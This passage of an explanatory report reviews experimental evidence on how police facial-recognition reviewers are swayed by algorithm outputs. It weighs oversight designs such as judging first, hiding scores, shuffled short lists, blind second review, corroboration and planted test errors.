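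*AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of this on 86 people, with an algorithm that judged 92.5% of the face pairs correctly. In one condition, participants saw the algorithm's answer alongside the faces. In another, they answered first, saw the algorithm's answer only if it contradicted theirs, and could then change their answer.

| Result | Answer shown with the faces | Answer shown only after a disagreement |
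|---|---|---|
| Participants' overall accuracy | 92.3% | 93.2% |
| Share of the algorithm's wrong answers they ended up agreeing with | 28% | 38% |
| Share of the algorithm's correct answers they rejected | 6% | 4% |

The difference in overall accuracy was not statistically significant, but judging first made participants worse at catching the algorithm's errors. For about 26% of its wrong answers, they made the same mistake, so no disagreement prompted a second look. For another 12%, they were right at first but then switched to the wrong answer.

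This version would work badly for police, because their software only proposes matches. If the software showed its answer only after a disagreement, reviewers would reconsider their rejections but never their acceptances. A police force could instead let reviewers withdraw a match after seeing the score, but not add one. That would lose some good leads, because reviewers couldn't reverse a mistaken rejection. Participants who wrongly disagreed with the algorithm corrected themselves 59% of the time after seeing its answer.

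Letting people choose when to see the algorithm's answer did not help either. In another of Kokje and colleagues' experiments, 80 participants asked for the answer on 27% of the pairs and usually followed it, but they were no more accurate overall than when they always saw it.

Doctors respond in a similar way. Fogliato, Lungren and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, found that clinicians who recorded a provisional reading of a scan agreed less with the AI afterwards, whether it was right or wrong. Recording the reading took no extra time overall. But when these clinicians disagreed with the AI, they were less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion.

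People are also more easily swayed by an algorithm when they are unsure of their first answer. In Hua and colleagues' experiment, participants judged each pair before they saw the algorithm's answer. When that answer was wrong, they switched to it on 33% of the pairs where they had only been guessing, but on 7% of those where they had been certain. Recording confidence along with the first answer would therefore help auditors find the decisions the algorithm influenced most.

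The experiments so far offer stronger support for having reviewers judge first to reveal the machine's influence than to catch more errors.

### Hiding scores and ranks, and shortening the list

The random scores in Stewart and Kukucka's experiment changed how similar the faces seemed, but not whom people picked. The three innocent candidates, with scores of 98, 90 and 84, each received about a third of the identifications.

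Similarity scores don't seem to help people catch errors either. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, showed 75 people an algorithm's "match" or "mismatch", with or without a similarity score. The score made them more certain. It also raised their accuracy by about one percentage point, but only because they did better when the algorithm was right. Mueller and colleagues' participants were less biased when they saw a score than when they saw a label. So if a system has to show something before the reviewer answers, a score alone may be better than a label alone or both together.

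More direct evidence about ranks comes from fingerprints rather than faces. Stewart and Kukucka describe an experiment in which researchers shuffled the order of fingerprint search results. Examiners spent longer on whichever print was at the top and were more likely to call it a match, whether or not it was one.

Shuffling a candidate list would remove this bias but make the search slower. In NIST's older test, an examiner with a ranked list of 50 faces looked at 3 on average before finding the right one. With a shuffled list, the average would be about 25, and the examiner would have to check all 50 if the person was not on the list. At 30 seconds a face, 50 faces take 25 minutes and 10 faces take 5 minutes, so shuffling is much more practical with a short list.

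Short lists may also help on their own. *Humans and algorithms for facial recognition* (Heyer, Semmler and Hendrickson, 2018) examines how list length affects reviewers, and according to Stewart and Kukucka, longer lists reduce accuracy. But with a short list, the right person may be just below the cutoff.

Stewart and Kukucka also suggest two practices from eyewitness research. Police could remind reviewers that the person may not be on the list, and show the candidates one at a time so that reviewers don't simply choose the closest likeness. These practices might help because, in their own study, 74% of participants picked someone from the list with scores and 57% from the list with biographical details, even though the criminal was on neither list.

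### Starting with the probe image

Forensic examiners sometimes use a procedure called linear sequential unmasking. The examiner studies the evidence from the crime scene and writes down its distinctive features before seeing the suspect's sample. Any later change to the notes stays on the record. In a face search, the reviewer would describe the ears, hairline and any scars in the probe image before opening the candidate list.

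Reviewers can guard against circular reasoning by noting the probe image's features before the search. A reviewer who has just seen a candidate with a scarred chin may think they see the scar in a blurred patch of the probe image. If the earlier notes don't include a scar, a supervisor can see that the candidate's photograph may have suggested it.

Evidence from other forensic fields is stronger on the problem of bias than on how to prevent it. Stewart and Kukucka cite a study in which fingerprint examiners changed 17% of their earlier judgements after hearing that the suspect had confessed or had an alibi. Both they and Curley, Breese and colleagues (2025), in *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions*, recommend sequential unmasking for faces, but neither team tested it.

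The notes would take a few minutes per search. Sometimes the reviewer would be unable to name a single distinctive feature, for example when the face is turned away and in shadow, as in the Dillon case. The picture is then probably too poor to search with.

### Making reviewers stop and think

A "cognitive forcing function" is a design feature that interrupts automatic acceptance. The idea comes from medicine and aviation, where a checklist or a "diagnostic time-out" makes people pause before they act. A face search system could require reviewers to wait before accepting a match, or to give the best reason to think it is wrong.

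*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) found that such features reduced overreliance on an AI's advice more than explanations did. The study used a nutrition task. Kokje and colleagues point out that the reported results combine several designs, so it is hard to tell which of them worked.

These designs have substantial drawbacks. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that people often found the most effective designs frustrating or cumbersome, and that too much disruption can overload people and make them perform worse. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, people who enjoy effortful thinking benefited disproportionately. A police force would therefore see less improvement in reviewers who don't enjoy it, although they are the ones who most need the help.

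Forcing functions can also fail. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people who assessed psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three forcing designs did not reduce the bias from AI recommendations. They may work better for face matching, because the reviewer can compare the faces.

In five studies with a total of 731 participants, also cited in *AI Watchdog*, explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the task alone. Checking a face match saves no effort, because the reviewer still has to compare the two faces, which is the whole task.

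Written reasons are a milder way to make people think. The Metropolitan Police's policy already requires them for accepted matches, and could also require a sentence or two for rejections, so that neither answer is easier to give. But people learn to write reasons without thinking. If 40 reports in a row cite "similar eyes and nose", they are little better than 40 clicks. A supervisor could test the reasons by showing them to a colleague with several faces and asking which face they describe.

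### Limits on workload

Reviewers make more mistakes when hurried, even without any influence from the machine. In Hua and colleagues' experiment, unaided accuracy was about 68% when people saw the faces for 10 seconds and 63% when they saw them for 2. *Measuring Accuracy Facial Forensics Comparisons* reports that specialists' advantage over other people is greatest when they have longer to look, so rushing them is especially wasteful.

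Breaks may not be enough to keep reviewers accurate. Kokje and colleagues cite an experiment in which enforced rest and moving between desks did not maintain accuracy over a long face-matching task. A cap on the number of comparisons per shift therefore seems safer than longer breaks, although the experiments don't establish what the cap should be.

The staffing needed would be manageable. British police had about 216,000 searches with at least one possible match to review in the year to March 2026. If each reviewer handled 20 a day for 220 days a year, the police would need about 49 reviewers. At ten minutes per search, each reviewer would spend a little over three hours a day comparing faces and could do other work the rest of the time.

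Police could also reduce the number of comparisons by sending reviewers only the doubtful cases. In Kokje and colleagues' experiments, the algorithm's mistakes clustered around its threshold, so matches with borderline scores deserve the most attention. Reviewers may prefer this too. In the workshops in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, participants had 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 exam answers. Many tried to check every answer, which they found frustrating and ineffective, and they were happier concentrating on borderline cases. But a lookalike can also score very high, so police should not arrest anyone on the basis of an unchecked match, however high its score.

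### Selecting and training reviewers

Police can choose reviewers who are good at telling faces apart. Forensic examiners and super-recognisers do much better than ordinary staff in experiments, but the super-recogniser label alone is unreliable. Curley and colleagues cite a study of 30 police officers who had passed a screening test as super-recognisers, in which only three were consistently better than average across three difficult face-matching tests. A force would have to test each person more than once, on pictures like those they would see at work.

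Training seems to help less than selection. Curley and colleagues cite a review of 12 studies which found that the training given to facial reviewers did not improve accuracy overall and lowered it in half of the studies. Training can still teach people things they need to know, such as that a match is only a lead, but according to a US government report cited by Stewart and Kukucka, only 5% of FBI agents who used facial recognition had completed formal training in it.

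Neither skill nor experience protects people from outside influence. Misleading information affected experienced crime scene investigators as much as it affected students in the only study Stewart and Kukucka know of that compared the two groups directly. People may not notice the influence either. In Barragan and colleagues' study, the algorithm influenced participants more when faces were masked, but the participants were no less confident. A police force therefore can't rely on good reviewers to ask for help when they need it.

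### A second reviewer who does not know the first answer

Two reviewers who make the same mistakes are little better than one, so the second should not know what the first decided. Curley and colleagues tested how knowing an earlier decision affects people's judgement. They showed 195 people short videos of a man in a corridor, followed by a photograph of either the same man or one who looked similar. Before some photographs, participants read that a super-recogniser had already accepted or rejected the match, but these verdicts were random.

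| What participants read | Wrong matches accepted | Correct matches accepted |
|---|---|---|
| The super-recogniser accepted the match | 25% | 84% |
| No verdict | 21% | 82% |
| The super-recogniser rejected the match | 17% | 76% |

The verdicts influenced participants, although the difference between an acceptance and no verdict was not statistically significant. Rejections had a clearer effect, and also made participants reject correct matches. Participants with a better memory for faces were no more resistant, though only one participant scored high enough to count as a super-recogniser. The task also relied on memory, while a police reviewer can look at both pictures at once.

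To hide the first reviewer's verdict from the second, police would have to mix in cases that the first rejected. If the second reviewer saw only accepted matches, they would know the first had accepted them all. Suppose first reviewers accept a candidate in a fifth of the 216,000 searches. The second reviewers would then have about 43,000 accepted cases to check, or 86,000 with an equal number of rejected ones. At 20 cases a day each, checking all 86,000 would take about 20 more staff. Rechecking rejected cases would also uncover good leads that the first reviewers had missed.

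Another drawback of keeping reviewers apart is that people can do better when they work together. Curley and colleagues cite experiments by Dowsett and Burton in which pairs matched faces more accurately than individuals, partly because the weaker member adopted the stronger one's answers. Police could get some of the benefits of both independence and collaboration by having reviewers record their answers separately, then discuss any disagreement. The log should keep the original answers, since they are the only evidence that the two judgements were separate.

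### Corroboration before arrest

Evidence that has nothing to do with appearance can expose a false match between lookalikes, but only if it is strong enough.

Suppose 100 matches reach detectives and half of them are wrong. If the only other evidence is that the suspect is about the right height, which is true of one person in five, 10 of the 50 innocent people will also fit. Of the 60 suspects who remain, one in six is innocent. If the evidence is instead a phone record that would place only one innocent person in 1,000 at the scene, almost none of the 50 will remain. This assumes that the detective chose the test in advance, because a detective who checks 20 weak facts and reports only the ones that fit can make nearly anyone look guilty.

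No experiments have tested whether a duty to corroborate reduces wrongful arrests. The support for such a duty comes from the arithmetic and the known cases. Jalil Richardson's timecards and Angela Lipps's bank records existed before their arrests, and could have ended their respective cases if a detective had obtained them.

Corroboration takes a lot of detectives' time, and a call to a suspect's employer may warn a guilty one to run or destroy evidence. Bank and phone records may also require a court order. These are good reasons to let police act faster when someone is in immediate danger, but weak ones in a shoplifting case that is already several weeks old. The detective also has to know that the name came from a face search. Police in two of the counties that pursued Kimberlee Williams did not know this.

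### Planting known errors

A problem with all these designs is that police seldom know how many errors their reviewers miss. Airports can measure this for their baggage screeners. Software adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag, and the screener has to spot it. Afterwards the screener learns that it was a test. The airport knows which images contained a false threat, so it can count both hits and misses.

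A police force could do the same by adding faces of people who can't have committed the crime. Stewart and Kukucka suggest using lookalikes who were already dead when it happened. They compare the usual candidate list to a line-up containing only suspects, where no choice is obviously wrong. If a reviewer picked one of the added faces, the force would know it was a mistake.

The force would also need to plant correct matches, such as two photographs of the same volunteer taken years apart. Otherwise a reviewer who rejected everything would get a perfect score. The force could then calculate the share of planted wrong matches each reviewer rejects (their catch rate) and the share of planted correct matches they reject.

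A reviewer can get a perfect score on a small test and still miss many wrong matches in practice. If a reviewer misses a share *m* of wrong matches, the chance of catching *n* in a row is (1 − *m*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *m* gives the highest miss rate reasonably compatible with a perfect score.

| Planted wrong matches, all caught | The true miss rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
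| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

A busy search unit could plant 100 errors in a few months. A live facial recognition team that gets a dozen alerts per deployment would take much longer, because planting two errors each time would require 50 deployments. But the Metropolitan Police reported only 12 false alerts in all of 2025, so planting errors may be the only practical way to measure how well its officers catch them.

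The system must remove a planted false match before anyone can act on it, or the test could cause a wrongful stop. The planted faces must also be as hard to tell apart as those in real cases, or the test will overstate how well reviewers catch errors.

Planting errors also makes errors more common, which may change how reviewers work. Papesh and Goldinger found that people missed far more mismatches when these were rare. But when Kokje and colleagues cut the share of mismatches from 50% to 10% or 5%, accuracy did not change significantly, though participants were more inclined to answer "match". They suggest that Papesh and Goldinger's use of feedback may explain the difference. If rarity does make reviewers careless, regularly planting errors could keep them alert, and a force that stopped doing so could no longer rely on the catch rate it measured while planting them.

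### Testing for compliance with Article 14

Planted errors could also make it cheaper to test whether oversight is "effective", as Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) proposes tests of reviewers that are expensive to run. A system that planted errors during normal work would collect much of the data automatically.

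The three researchers also suggest comparing different oversight designs to see which works best. For example, a police force could randomly assign some reviewers ranked lists and others shuffled ones. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the catch rate from 70% to 80%, the force would need about 290 planted errors under each design, and more if reviewers differed greatly in skill. Few forces could manage that many alone, but many search the same national database and could pool their results.

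A new algorithm is a good reason to retest reviewers, because it finds different lookalikes and may change how much they trust it. The Act does not set a pass mark. A regulator could set one based on the number of wrong matches it was willing to let through each year, but it would need to count the matches as well as test the reviewers.

### Green's proposal to justify the system first

Testing reviewers on the job comes too late for the people they have already failed. Green proposes that government agencies justify an algorithm in two stages before they adopt it. The agency would first have to show that an algorithm is appropriate for the decision at all, and that evidence supports its planned form of human oversight. The public would then have to be able to review this justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval.

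Green's proposal would reverse the burden of proof. At present, critics have to show that review fails, often by finding people who were wrongly arrested. Under the proposal, a police force that planned to rely on two reviewers would have to show in advance that two reviewers catch enough errors.

Good evidence about a system may not exist until somebody uses it. Laboratory results from volunteers are a poor guide to how a particular police unit will perform, and a force can't study its own reviewers before it has any. A limited trial on old, solved cases would avoid much of this problem, because the force could run searches and count errors without arresting anyone. Democratic approval is a weaker safeguard of accuracy, since voters or councillors may approve a tool because they want more arrests. But it does make the police state their reasons in public, where others can challenge them.

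### Whether to forbid some uses

If reviewers can't catch the errors in a particular use of facial recognition, requiring review only makes that use look safer than it is. Critics therefore argue that lawmakers should forbid such uses. Lawmakers could start with searches that use pictures too poor for anyone to compare, and with arrests based on a match alone. A ban is also easier to enforce than a duty to review carefully, because it is simpler for an inspector to find out whether a search took place than whether a reviewer thought about the result.

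Supporters of the technology can reply that comparing faces is not the only safeguard. A detective who finds strong independent evidence can safely use a match that no reviewer could have verified, so it would be enough to forbid arrests without such evidence, rather than restrict searches. Reviewers' failures may also be fixable. In the London trials, a threshold of 0.61 instead of 0.55 would have prevented all nine wrong stops with published scores. If police lose the technology, they will rely more on other methods, including eyewitnesses, whose mistakes also send innocent people to jail.

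The reply is persuasive for retrospective searches, as long as police do corroborate matches. Inspectors in Britain found that some investigators did not, which strengthens the case for banning searches in any force that can't show its detectives follow the rule. The reply is less persuasive when officers have to act before they can corroborate a match. In a brief, polite stop after a live alert, the identity check itself serves as corroboration, and an error usually does little harm. A use in which the match leads straight to handcuffs or detention is much harder to defend, because the whole burden of finding the error then falls on the innocent person.

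### One search from start to finish

Suppose a doorbell camera films a man leaving a burgled house, and the detective has no suspect. The table shows how police could apply the designs above to a facial recognition search for the man. "Tested on faces" means that experiments with faces have examined the measure or the problem it addresses, not that the measure has worked in a police force.

| Step | What happens | Evidence |
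|---|---|---|
| 1. Check the picture | Someone outside the investigation confirms where the picture came from, that it shows one face and that nobody has altered it. Poor pictures go no further. | Untested as a rule, though lower-quality video reduced accuracy in tests on faces |
| 2. Describe the face | The first reviewer, who knows nothing about the case, notes the man's distinctive features before the search. | Borrowed from other forensic fields |
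| 3. Shorten the list | The system returns ten candidates. | Tested on faces |
| 4. Hide the scores | The reviewer sees no scores, names or criminal records. | Tested on faces, with mixed results for scores |
| 5. Shuffle the list | The candidates appear one at a time in random order. | Borrowed from fingerprint and eyewitness research |
| 6. Plant known errors | In some searches, the list includes a lookalike who can't be the burglar. | Borrowed from airports and line-ups |
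| 7. Answer first | The reviewer records "same", "different" or "can't tell" for each face, with a level of confidence. | Tested on faces, with mixed results |
| 8. Give reasons | The reviewer explains acceptances and rejections alike. | Borrowed from other tasks with AI advice |
| 9. Reveal the scores | The reviewer may now withdraw a match but not add one. The log keeps both answers. | Untested |
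| 10. Repeat the review | A second reviewer judges the same faces without knowing the first result. If they still disagree after discussing it, the search ends without a match. | Influence of an earlier verdict tested on faces; the full procedure untested |
| 11. Corroborate | The detective learns that the name came from a face search, and looks for strong evidence unrelated to appearance before any line-up or arrest. | Untested in experiments; supported by case reports |
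| 12. Record the outcome | The detective reports whether the match proved right, and both reviewers find out. | Untested |

The two reviews together might take half an hour of staff time, and the detective's enquiries a few days. For a burglary, that delay is unlikely to matter much. If the man had abducted a child, police could keep reviewers on call and start looking for him while the reviewers worked. If officers found him with the child, that would be much better evidence than the match.
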